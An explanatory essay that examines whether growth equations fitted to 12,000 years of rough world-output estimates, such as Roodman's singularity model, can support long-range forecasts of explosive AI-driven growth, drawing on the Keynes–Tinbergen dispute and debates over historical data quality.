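# Whether economic growth models and sparse history can support long-range forecasts of transformative technology

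## Growth models and the forecasts drawn from them

Economic growth models are equations that describe how an economy's output changes over time. Economists build them mostly to explain the growth of the last two centuries or to compare policies. A smaller literature, dating from 1960, applies similar equations to estimates of world population or output over thousands of years and extrapolates them into the future. Growth sped up markedly at least twice in that period, first with farming and then with industry. Some of the equations that match this history imply another speed-up this century, and writers who take that implication seriously usually name artificial intelligence as the likeliest cause. AI would then be a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the economy about as much as farming or industry did. These projections rest on a few dozen estimates, many of them rough,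 from a period in which no machine could do all human work. Researchers disagree about whether such a record can support forecasts of such a technology.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's gross domestic product, which Our World in Data defines as the value added in a year by all of a country's producers of goods and services. Counting only the value added by each producer avoids counting flour twice, once on its own and once as part of a loaf of bread. To compare distant years, statisticians adjust for inflation and differences in living costs and state the result in the dollars of one chosen year.

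In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) puts gross world product (GWP) in 2019 at about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. He estimates GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400 per person per year, a standard guess at the value of bare subsistence.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation of the doubling time in years. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but takes more than 2,000 years at 0.03%. World growth is now close to 3%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment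 props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

In this literature, explosive growth means that GWP grows by more than 30% a year. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), another Open Philanthropy study. A 30% rate is roughly ten times the present one and would double the world economy in a little over two and a half years.

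### The growth equation

One short equation lies behind much of the debate:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the level of output, and s is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent B, the scale effect, determines how strongly g rises with y.

If B is zero, y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, and the growth rate is always s. That is exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. With B = 1, an economy that has doubled in size grows at twice its old rate; with B = 0.5, at about 1.4 times its old rate. This is superexponential growth, and its doubling times shrink. (People often say "exponential" when they mean this second thing.)

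*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, traces the equation to a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Their reasoning helps explain what B represents. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. With such interactions, the growth rate can depend on the size of the total population, so B need not be zero.

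A positive B has an odd consequence, which takes only a few steps to derive. When output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B%. Output itself rises at the rate g, so the growth rate rises at the rate B·g. In symbols:

dg/dt = B·g²

The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, is easier to follow. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −(1/g²)·(dg/dt), and that comes to exactly −B. So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is today's growth rate, and it therefore reaches zero after

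T = 1/(B·g0)

years. When 1/g reaches zero, g is infinite, and so is output. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

If B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate from GWP figures since 10,000 BCE, and g0 = 3%, then T = 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The table tracks this economy over that period and compares it with one that keeps growing at 3%. Growth rates are instantaneous, and output starts at 1.

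| Years from now | Growth rate, B = 0.55 | Output, B = 0.55 | Output, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 55 | 32% | 76 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 300% | about 4,300 | 6.0 |

For the first twenty years the two economies are hard to tell apart. The superexponential one passes 30% growth after about 54.5 years, six years before the singularity. Its output can become infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many such doublings add up to 61 years, much as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one.

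The waiting time is very sensitive to the formula's inputs. Lowering today's growth rate from 3% to 2% raises T to 91 years, and halving B doubles T. The formula also uses the observed growth rate for today, whereas a fitted model generates its own. Roodman's fit has a median singularity date as early as 2047 because, at the present level of output, his curve implies faster growth than the world economy has recently had.

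Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Roodman takes an infinity as a sign that an equation is outside the range where it is accurate, because a factor that was once safe to neglect has come to matter. One such factor may be the time real inventions take to catch on. In the equation, innovation arrives in infinitely small steps and spreads around the world instantly. Such delays rule out infinite output but still allow very large output.

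### Fitted curves and structural models

There are two ways to arrive at an equation like this one, and they rest on different evidence.

To fit a curve to past output, a researcher takes dated GWP estimates, picks a family of curves, and searches for the values of s and B that bring the curve closest to the points. Roodman's more careful version adds a term for steady depreciation and a stream of random shocks, so that actual history is one of many possible histories. In another, an epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. His model still has only one variable, GWP, whose growth is determined by GWP itself and chance. Workers, machines and inventions do not appear separately.

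A structural model starts from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from given inputs. The most common form, called Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is often set near one third. Doubling capital and labour together then doubles output, since one could simply build a copy of every factory and staff it. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, because the same workers have to run twice the machines. Economists call this diminishing returns. A second set of equations describes how the inputs change: capital, for instance, grows by the share of output that people invest and shrinks as machines wear out.

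Each number in a structural model represents something specific, so economists can often check it against evidence other than the output series, such as investment rates or the share of income that goes to wages. They can also change one part of the model without changing the rest. Trammell and Korinek do this in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), where they replace the usual relationship between capital and labour with one in which machines can substitute for workers. A curve fitted to GWP has no term that could be changed to represent this substitution. However, the extra detail in structural models requires more assumptions, any of which may be wrong.

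### Growth from outside the model and growth from within

Structural models differ in where growth ultimately comes from. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, investment adds to capital, but diminishing returns prevent capital from driving growth forever. Lasting growth comes from labour and technology, which are exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets them outside the model. For example, the modeller might take population from a United Nations projection and assume that technology advances 1% a year. The economy then settles into steady growth at a rate determined by these assumptions. Davidson looked at papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most treat technology as exogenous, typically advancing at a constant rate, and that all treat labour as exogenous.

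The alternative is to let the model generate technology and population, which economists call making them endogenous. Economists also call ideas non-rival, because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while only one can use a particular machine. Doubling all the workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, so doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. Where food is scarce, more output also feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again.

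Roodman illustrates the first link with a small worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much output to invest, the economy now adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. After one more round, the same arithmetic gives 42 units of each input and an output of 1,764. If technology instead stays at one unit, output runs 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

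The example also connects the two families of model. Output is always the square of the common input level, and the increase in each input is proportional to output. In continuous time, these two relations reduce to g = s·y^B with B = 0.5. (Its closeness to the fitted 0.55 is not evidence for either number, because the example's exponents were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) Roodman shows more generally that as a model with several endogenous inputs approaches its singularity, each input comes to follow a one-variable equation of this type. He also finds that constant positive growth almost never arises in a model whose inputs are all endogenous. It appears when the modeller adds an input that grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

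### Four kinds of statement about the future

People use growth models to support claims that differ in how far they depart from past experience and how much their authors assert.

A short extrapolation extends recent experience a little way forward. In October 2026, for example, the IMF forecast that world output would grow by 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times. Growth of that size is familiar, and national accounts will soon show whether the forecast was right. The forecast still depends on assumptions, and those listed in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) include an average oil price of $87.39 a barrel in 2027 and governments keeping to their established policies.

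A deep forecast predicts the timing, size or character of a change that is decades or more away and outside the range of past experience. An example is the forecast that world growth will first pass 30% a year around 2043, which Davidson gives as the median prediction of Roodman's model. A forecast that growth will stay near 2 or 3% until 2100 extends further ahead but isn't deep in this sense, because it predicts nothing new. It does, however, imply that no unprecedented change will come.

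A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if some condition were met. Trammell and Korinek, for example, project that if machines can fully replace workers in production, growth will accelerate dramatically and labour's share of income will fall towards zero. They say they do not assess how probable their scenarios are. If machines never replace workers, the projection will not have failed, because its condition was never met.

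A scenario describes one way events could unfold, with no claim that they will. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy takes off, uses up its natural resources and collapses. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, but uses it to show that a model with accelerating growth need not predict growth that lasts forever.

A conditional projection can become a long-range forecast without any change to the model if someone assigns a probability to its condition. For example, using invented numbers, a forecaster might give full automation by 2080 a 50% chance, and explosive growth by 2100 a 40% chance if that automation happens. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of explosive growth by 2100 through this route, and any other routes would add to it. A production function helps mainly with estimating the 40%. The 50% is a forecast about technology, and most of the evidence for it has to come from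 other sources.

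## The argument against deep forecasts, premise by premise

A forecaster who extrapolates a curve fitted to past output does not have to estimate when machines will replace workers. Roodman's curve yields a date for explosive growth without containing any term for machines. Critics of this shortcut hold that no growth model, whether a fitted curve or a structural one, can support a deep forecast. Their argument has four premises:

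1. History holds few independent observations of large changes in growth.
2. Rival models fit those observations about equally well and disagree about what happens afterwards.
3. Past changes came from processes that may not resemble the next one.
4. Mathematics draws out the consequences of assumptions and adds no evidence, so theory cannot make up for the missing data.

They conclude that growth models give no reliable deep forecast.

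The record covers about 12,000 years but contains only two accelerations on the scale of farming and industry. Extra data points add limited evidence because nearby years are not independent. World output in 1951 resembled output in 1950 largely because the people, machines and institutions were the same. Many early figures are also rough, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel considers some of them little better than guesses.

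With so few cases, quite different curves can pass close to all the points. The two economies in the earlier table differ in size by only about a seventh after twenty years, a gap that errors in historical estimates could easily hide. But after sixty years they differ by a factor of about 700.

The premise about processes would matter even if the data were perfect. Farming and industry raised growth partly by supporting more people, who made more inventions. If machines did the inventing, growth might speed up by other means or meet other limits. Much of a 2008 dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was about how relevant the old cases are to the new one.

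The premise about mathematics is a reply to anyone who hopes that theory will pick out the right curve. The derivation of the formula T = 1/(B·g0) for the years until a singularity is beyond dispute, but the answer of 61 years is only as good as the input of 0.55. William Nordhaus made a similar complaint about a computer model of the world economy in "Measurement Without Data" (1973). The premise also applies to bolder claims for theory. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, maintains that standard growth models predict explosive growth once advanced AI is in wide use. If so, the prediction follows from the modeller's assumptions about AI.

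As it stands, though, this premise is too weak to support the critics' conclusion. Some assumptions of growth theory, such as diminishing returns to capital, have independent evidence, which can also support conclusions deduced from them that nobody had noticed. So the critics must also claim that the assumptions that determine forecasts of the far future are the poorly supported ones. That is plausible for assumptions about how easily machines can replace workers across the whole economy. But the claim depends on the current evidence, and new evidence could make it false.

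### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"No reliable deep forecast" can mean two things. On the strong reading, the models carry no information about the far future, so studying them should not change a reasonable person's expectations for 2100. On the weak reading, the models may shift those expectations somewhat but cannot support confident dates or magnitudes. The two readings need different versions of the premises.

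| Premise | Version that serves the weak conclusion | Version that serves the strong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | Too few to settle the date | None that bear on the question |
| Rival models | Some credible rivals give very different dates | The data favour no rival over any other |
| Different processes | There is a real chance that the next change works differently | The next change shares nothing relevant with past ones |
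| No evidence from mathematics | The assumptions that decide the date lack support | No relevant assumption has support |

The critic can argue for the weak conclusion in two ways. One is that scarce data and rival models leave the date uncertain even if the next change works exactly like the earlier ones. The other is that the next change may work differently, so even a perfectly measured curve would not determine the date. Both arguments also need the point about theory, because well-supported assumptions could otherwise determine the date when the data can't.

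The strong conclusion requires the right-hand column's version of the point about theory and at least one other entry from that column. Those entries are hard to defend. Two accelerations are a small sample, but knowing about them gives us more reason to expect a third.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weak conclusion can hold where the strong one fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that growth follows an accelerating law and a 90% chance that it is steady. She puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 60% under the accelerating law and 1% under steady growth, so her overall chance is about 7%. She then studies the historical record and judges it three times as likely under the accelerating law. Her 10% rises to 25%, and her overall chance of explosive growth rises to about 16%. If she also thinks there is an even chance that the past is no guide to the next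 change, her estimate should be halfway between 7% and 16%, or about 11%. The record carried some information, since it moved her from 7% to 11%, but she still has no date that she could defend with any confidence.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach much the same position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the text, under the direction and review of human researchers.) Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts of such systems to build scenarios and not as point estimates, partly because the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. They also hold that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, have real predictive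 value, so they in effect reject the strong conclusion.

Their evidence comes mainly from surveys, prediction markets and projections of computing power, so it applies to fitted growth curves only by analogy. But it does show how much forecast dates can vary. In one large expert survey they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median date for full automation had been 2164.

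### Keynes against Tinbergen

The argument predates the forecasts it is now used against. In a 1939 volume for the League of Nations, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out to test theories of the business cycle against statistics. He used multiple correlation analysis, now usually called multiple regression. To explain investment, for example, the method takes possible causes, such as profits and interest rates, and finds the weights that make their weighted sum track investment most closely. The weight on profits is an estimate of how strongly profits affect investment.

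John Maynard Keynes (1939), in *Official Papers*, a review section of the *Economic Journal*, argued that the weights mean nothing unless the economist supplies a complete list of the significant causes. If three causes are on the list and a fourth also matters, the economist cannot use the method to find the relative importance of the three. Every cause must also be measurable. Keynes thought this ruled out any problem in which politics, psychology, or "the progress of invention and the state of expectation" might be significant, and long-run growth is surely such a problem.

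Keynes worried about causes that are not independent of each other, and about effects that act back on their causes. For example, profits may drive investment, which in turn drives profits. Long-run growth models contain many such loops. The analyst must also know the mathematical form of the relationship beforehand. Tinbergen mostly assumed linear relationships, in which doubling the change in profits doubles its effect. Keynes called it ridiculous to suppose that all economic forces behave this way.

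His most important condition for any inference about the future was that the economic environment, apart from the listed causes, stay uniform over time. To test this, he proposed breaking the period into sub-periods, applying the method to each, and seeing whether the results roughly agree. If they do, there is some ground for projecting them forward, although nothing guarantees that the uniformity will last.

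Keynes also observed in the review that if a potentially important factor has varied very little, the data may give no clue to what a sharper change in it would do. He had in mind interest rates, which Tinbergen had found to have little influence on investment in a period when they barely moved. The same problem applies to forecasts of transformative technology. Every estimate of past output comes from an economy that needed people, so the long-run growth record may not show how an economy that didn't would grow.

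Tinbergen (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, accepted that the list must include all the relevant causes. He argued that minor omissions do no harm if they act like random noise and are unrelated to the listed causes, and that an analyst can check for problems in the residuals, the part of the data that the equation fails to explain. An analyst can also explain residuals using knowledge that can't be put into a data series. In 1933, for example, a strike kept house-building in Stockholm well below the level his equation gave. Tinbergen also pointed out that he had split the data into sub-periods, and cited the pages.

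Two of his defences work for the near future but not for deep forecasts. He justified straight lines by arguing that almost any curve is close to straight over a short enough interval, but the curves in the growth debate differ in how they bend over long intervals. He also claimed only that past reactions allow conclusions about the near future, if there is no reason to think that the laws behind them will change.

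Tinbergen added that when the structure does change, an economist can often tell which equation is affected and keep the others as they are. A new tariff, for example, alters the supply of certain imports but not the demand for them. He was less interested in forecasting than in what he called "variation problems", such as how the economy would respond if a government invested more in slumps. These are conditional projections, and his case for them doesn't depend on anyone being able to predict when the change will happen.

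The journal printed Keynes's answer directly after the reply. In *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment* (1940), he recalled the legend of the seventy translators who worked on the Hebrew scriptures in separate rooms and produced seventy identical Greek texts. He plainly doubted that seventy analysts working separately from the same statistics would also agree, and his doubt is an early form of the premise about rival models. But his position was closer to the weak conclusion than to the strong one. He didn't want the work to stop, noting that Newton, Boyle and Locke had all played with alchemy, and in the original review he had allowed that the method might suit simpler cases, such as investment in railway rolling stock.

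### What later econometrics did about the conditions

*Reconciling Keynes and Tinbergen?*, a study of how the economist Lawrence Klein viewed the dispute, reports that many economists remembered Keynes's review as destructive and uninformed. Yet much of the statistical work that followed dealt with the difficulties he had listed. In their dictionary article *econometrics*, Geweke, Horowitz and Pesaran (2008) credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first systematic defence against Keynes's criticisms. Haavelmo's answer, in 1943 and 1944, was to rely more on probability. An analyst who states a full probability model of how the data arose, including how observations depend on one another, can define and test for missing causes, wrong functional forms and unstable structures.

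The World Economics Association's *Keynes and Econometrics* links the demand for a complete list to the textbook problem of omitted variable bias. Hendry (2020), in *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*, describes one of the main remedies, starting from the most general model under consideration and simplifying it step by step. But with only a few dozen estimates of world output, a researcher who began with every plausible cause of growth would run out of observations before starting to simplify.

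Economic measurement has improved most for the modern period, which was already the best documented. Britain began compiling modern national accounts during the Second World War, and other countries built up regular series in the following years. No one can compile such accounts for the Bronze Age. Even for England in 1688, estimates differ. Hendry reports that Gregory King, a contemporary writer, put national income at £43 million, and that a modern reconstruction is 18% higher, at £50.8 million.

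Uniformity over time proved the hardest condition to meet. In Haavelmo's formal statement, a forecast can succeed only if future outcomes come from the same probability distribution as the sample data. Hendry argues that this condition matters most because, if it held, even a model with missing causes and crude assumptions would forecast about as well as it fitted the past, barring gross over-fitting.

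Hendry uses artificial data to show how wrong a model can be and still forecast well. He generates 40 observations from a known equation, leaves one of the true causes out of the forecasting model, and then changes the equation during the forecast period, so that each value depends half as strongly on the one before. One-step forecasts are barely less accurate, because the series still fluctuates around the same average. They fail when that average jumps, which econometricians call a location shift. In Hendry's account, such shifts explain why economic models failed repeatedly after the oil crises of the 1970s and again in the Great Recession. The models' forecasts kept returning to an average that no longer applied.

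A jump in world growth from 3% to 30% would be a very large location shift in the growth rate. Defenders of accelerating curves can reply that rising growth is part of the law in the equation g = s·y^B, so only s and B have to stay constant. Keynes's test would then be to estimate B separately for different eras and compare the results. Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Constant growth at a rising level of income implies a B near zero, whereas Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from total world output over 12,000 years. The two series measure different things, so the mismatch doesn't refute the curve, but it is the kind of disagreement that Keynes wanted analysts to look for before projecting anything forward.

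### Whether the argument proves too much

The usual expectation that growth will stay near 2 or 3% also rests on those 150 steady years, so the critics' premises apply to it too. Economists have only one long run of steady modern growth to study, and they have never seen such a run end. A law of constant growth fits the record, but so does a law under which growth holds steady for two centuries and then fades or takes off. The forces that kept growth steady may not last until 2100, and extrapolating with a formula adds no evidence here either. If these premises discredit a forecast of explosive growth in 2080, they should also discredit a confident forecast of 2% growth that year.

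Critics also can't avoid making assumptions about long-run growth by refusing to use a model. A government that promises pensions to people now in their twenties has to assume something about output in fifty years. If nobody writes the assumption down, nobody can examine it, and it will probably be that growth continues much as before, which amounts to assuming exponential growth.

The ordinary forecast assumes that nothing fundamental changes, which is a modest assumption over five years but a large one over 75. If the chance of a structural break were 1% a year (an invented figure), there would be a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, but only a 47% chance of getting through 75. This weakens the possible defence that the ordinary forecast assumes less. Tinbergen's restriction to the near future therefore counts against all long-range forecasts, including those that predict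 no fundamental change.

This objection succeeds against the strong conclusion. If we can learn nothing about the far future from models fitted to the past, then nobody has grounds to treat 2% growth as the default and explosive growth as the claim that needs special proof. The weak conclusion still holds, but its supporters have to give up confidence in steady growth as well.

The critic's best answer is that ignorance should widen a forecast, not move it to a rival curve. Someone who expected 2% growth and then learns that an accelerating curve also fits the past has reason to allow for more outcomes on both sides of 2%, including stagnation and collapse, but no reason to adopt that curve's dates. This seems right as a rule for the central estimate. It also explains what is wrong with inferring "a singularity around 2047" from "steady growth is uncertain".

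But widening a forecast around the same average growth rate raises the expected size of the economy. If growth over 75 years is certain to average 2%, output becomes 4.4 times as large. If average rates of 0%, 2% and 4% are equally likely instead, the middle outcome is still 4.4 times, but the average of the three outcomes is about 8.1 times, because compounding makes the gain from 4% growth much larger than the loss from 0% growth. A range wide enough to include a small chance of explosive growth would raise the average much further.

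Accepting a wider spread also means conceding part of the other side's claim. One argument in the Open Philanthropy study of explosive growth is that people who distrust all the growth stories should still give such growth some probability, because of their ignorance. A later summary from the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, makes the same point from history, saying that growth has sped up before and that, without a deeper understanding of why, it would be strange to rule out another acceleration. A critic who accepts the weak conclusion can agree with all of this and still dispute how much probability to give explosive growth.

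A forecaster can't get that number from ignorance alone. Suppose she knows only that growth has accelerated twice since 10,000 BCE, and wants the chance of a third acceleration by 2100. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years, at a constant rate per year, imply a chance of about 1%. But she could equally count by doublings of the world economy. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100. A constant rate per doubling then implies a chance of about one in three. Two events are far too few to show which way of counting is better. The first assumes that the chance of an acceleration depends on how much time passes, and the second that it depends on how much the economy grows. The second assumption is already close to the idea behind a positive B.

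## How much information long-run economic history contains

Two accelerations are a tiny sample, but the curves are fitted to many more data points. Roodman's preferred fit uses 36 estimates of gross world product between 10,000 BCE and 2019. How much these estimates add depends on their sources and on how many of them contain information that the others lack.

### Building the output series

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Roodman estimates it for each date by multiplying estimates of population and average income. His income figures come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who puts world income per person at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman uses the subsistence figure of $400.

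The income series for the first 11,500 years is based on only those four numbers, one of which is an assumption. For the dates in between, Roodman assumes that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. Income figures derived this way add no evidence beyond the population figures.

The rule can also get the direction of change wrong, as Roodman points out. The Black Death killed so many people in the fourteenth century that the survivors had more land each, and historians think average income in Europe rose. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because the rule makes income fall when population falls.

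The economist J. Bradford De Long used a different rule for a series that goes back to 1 million BCE. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied that relationship to ancient population growth. Roodman doubts that this relationship, which comes from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, also held when most people lived close to it. Over the first millennium, income per person falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's series but rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's rule.

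AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But his method guarantees some of that link for the early dates, because it assigns higher incomes, and so higher output, to periods of faster population growth.

### Population figures with shared ancestors

For most of the period, the output series is largely a population series. For 10,000 BCE onwards, Roodman takes his population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Many other authors give long-run figures, and their world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%.

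That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the authors took their figures from others instead of estimating them independently. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, traces this borrowing. Massimo Livi-Bacci took his earlier figures from Jean-Noël Biraben. Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper is the classic statement of the case for accelerating growth, relied mostly on McEvedy and Jones. Maddison made some estimates of his own but filled gaps with McEvedy and Jones's figures, and he drew on them heavily for every date before 1500.

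HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling, gives much wider margins: ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. It does not state how likely the true values are to lie within these margins. Even these may be too narrow for some regions. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire's population under Augustus, although some of its census figures survive, and by a factor of twenty for the population of the Americas in 1492.

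These errors may also follow a pattern. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. An economist who uses their population figures as a stand-in for economic growth is therefore partly measuring their opinions. Guinnane adds that their rounding makes the errors "non-classical". Many standard statistical corrections assume classical errors, which are random noise unrelated to the true value. Book and Sword goes further and charges that atlases of this kind tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. If so, their early figures can't show whether early growth was exponential.

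Before 10,000 BCE the evidence is even thinner. Hanson (2000) dismissed the usual figures, which the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, as "forty year old speculations" and used newer ones. One of these, a population of half a million, came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked the calculation and found that the paper's assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was in error. Roodman went back to Deevey's numbers because he found nothing clearly better, though his preferred fit leaves them out and starts in 10,000 BCE.

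One way Roodman allows for bad data is by giving each observation a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the HYDE margin written as a fraction. A figure for 10,000 BCE, with h = 1, counts a third as much as a modern one, and a figure for 1 CE counts a little under half as much. His rationale for the formula depends on errors at different dates being independent, which is doubtful because so many of the figures come from the same atlas.

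Second, he reruns the fit with all the old figures scaled up or down together, multiplying or dividing the earliest by about 2.7 and later ones by less. The scale effect B stays between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of the singularity moves only between 2043 and 2050. So his result would change little if the ancient world was somewhat bigger or smaller than he assumes. But the test covers only errors that run in the same direction. Critics question the timing of growth in the series, which would be wrong if, for example, the figure for 10,000 BCE were too high and the one for 1 CE too low.

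### Whether growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution

Everyone in the debate agrees that growth rose enormously in recent centuries. They disagree about whether that rise continued a trend thousands of years old or was a one-off change. Only data from before those centuries could show such a trend directly.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the available datasets to test what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis. This is Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, or B = 1 in the notation used here. He found very little support for it. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

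Even taken at face value, the old figures don't show a clear trend. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, the confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero, which means plain exponential growth, is well inside that range. He puts little weight on this result because a test on unreliable data is weak evidence either way.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented at length on Garfinkel's post, disagrees with much of it but accepts this point about the data. His arithmetic shows how much depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Starting from 4 million people, that implies an absurd 52 billion in 1 CE, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE and then sped up.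 But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period and 400 million people in 1 CE. That result is far less absurd, and most of the evidence for an ancient acceleration disappears. Christiano thinks an error of a factor of 1.5 in the 1 CE estimate could matter this much, and the HYDE margin for that year allows for a larger error.

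Garfinkel also looked for evidence that doesn't come from the atlases. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date charcoal, seeds and bones, and they treat the number of dated remains from a period as a rough guide to how many people lived then. The regional records he collected often show isolated bursts of rapid growth well before 1 CE, which archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming. If growth was already fast in some of those millennia, the supposed speed-up after 1 CE may not have happened. Garfinkel judges that the best-grounded datasets are at least weakly in tension with a steady upward trend.

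Another radiocarbon study casts doubt on the first of the two great accelerations. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. Roodman, by contrast, reads the records in Garfinkel's review as showing that farming accelerated growth separately in different regions.

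Christiano distrusts radiocarbon counts for tracking changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they make, especially in comparisons between farmers and foragers. A village that builds in timber and stores grain may leave more datable material per person than a camp of hunters. He adds that random fluctuations around a smooth acceleration would also produce bursts, so an analyst who draws a dividing line just before each burst can always find a revolution. Garfinkel partly agrees. He gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for choosing between the two accounts, and thinks the other ancient datasets probably are close to useless for this.

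Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 does little to rule out Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His interval excludes 1, but it includes zero and many positive values, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. The pre-industrial population data are therefore compatible both with no acceleration and with nearly as much acceleration as Roodman's curve requires.

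Christiano argues that discarding the shaky early figures should leave everyone with their prior beliefs and the better evidence from after 1500, which he thinks favours continuous acceleration. He estimates that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 provide about a third of the evidence that could distinguish the rival accounts. Garfinkel replies that the figures after 1500 have problems too. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. American crops such as maize and potatoes also reached the Old World soon after 1500, and the resulting surge in population may have been an ecological fluke.

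*A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes post by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration. Garfinkel concludes that we are largely ignorant about growth rates before the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off transition explains the later rise at least as well as a long trend does. The evidence so far supports his claim of ignorance better than any claim that early growth was flat. The old figures are unreliable, which removes support for the trend but provides little evidence against it.

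### Effective sample size

Better archaeology could reduce these errors, but it can't increase the number of independent events. The effective sample size of a data series is the number of independent observations that it is worth for the question at hand. Take a series of n yearly values, each with a correlation of ρ with the value before, and with correlations that fade steadily over longer gaps. For estimating the series' average, its effective sample size is roughly

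n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.9, this comes to about 5, so a century of such data gives an estimate of the average no more precise than five independent observations would.

Measuring output more often helps little and can even mislead. Annual figures are available from 1950 onwards, but Roodman prefers to use one per decade. With the annual figures, his estimate of B falls from 0.55 to 0.43. He suspects that short-run recoveries from booms and slumps contaminate the larger sample.

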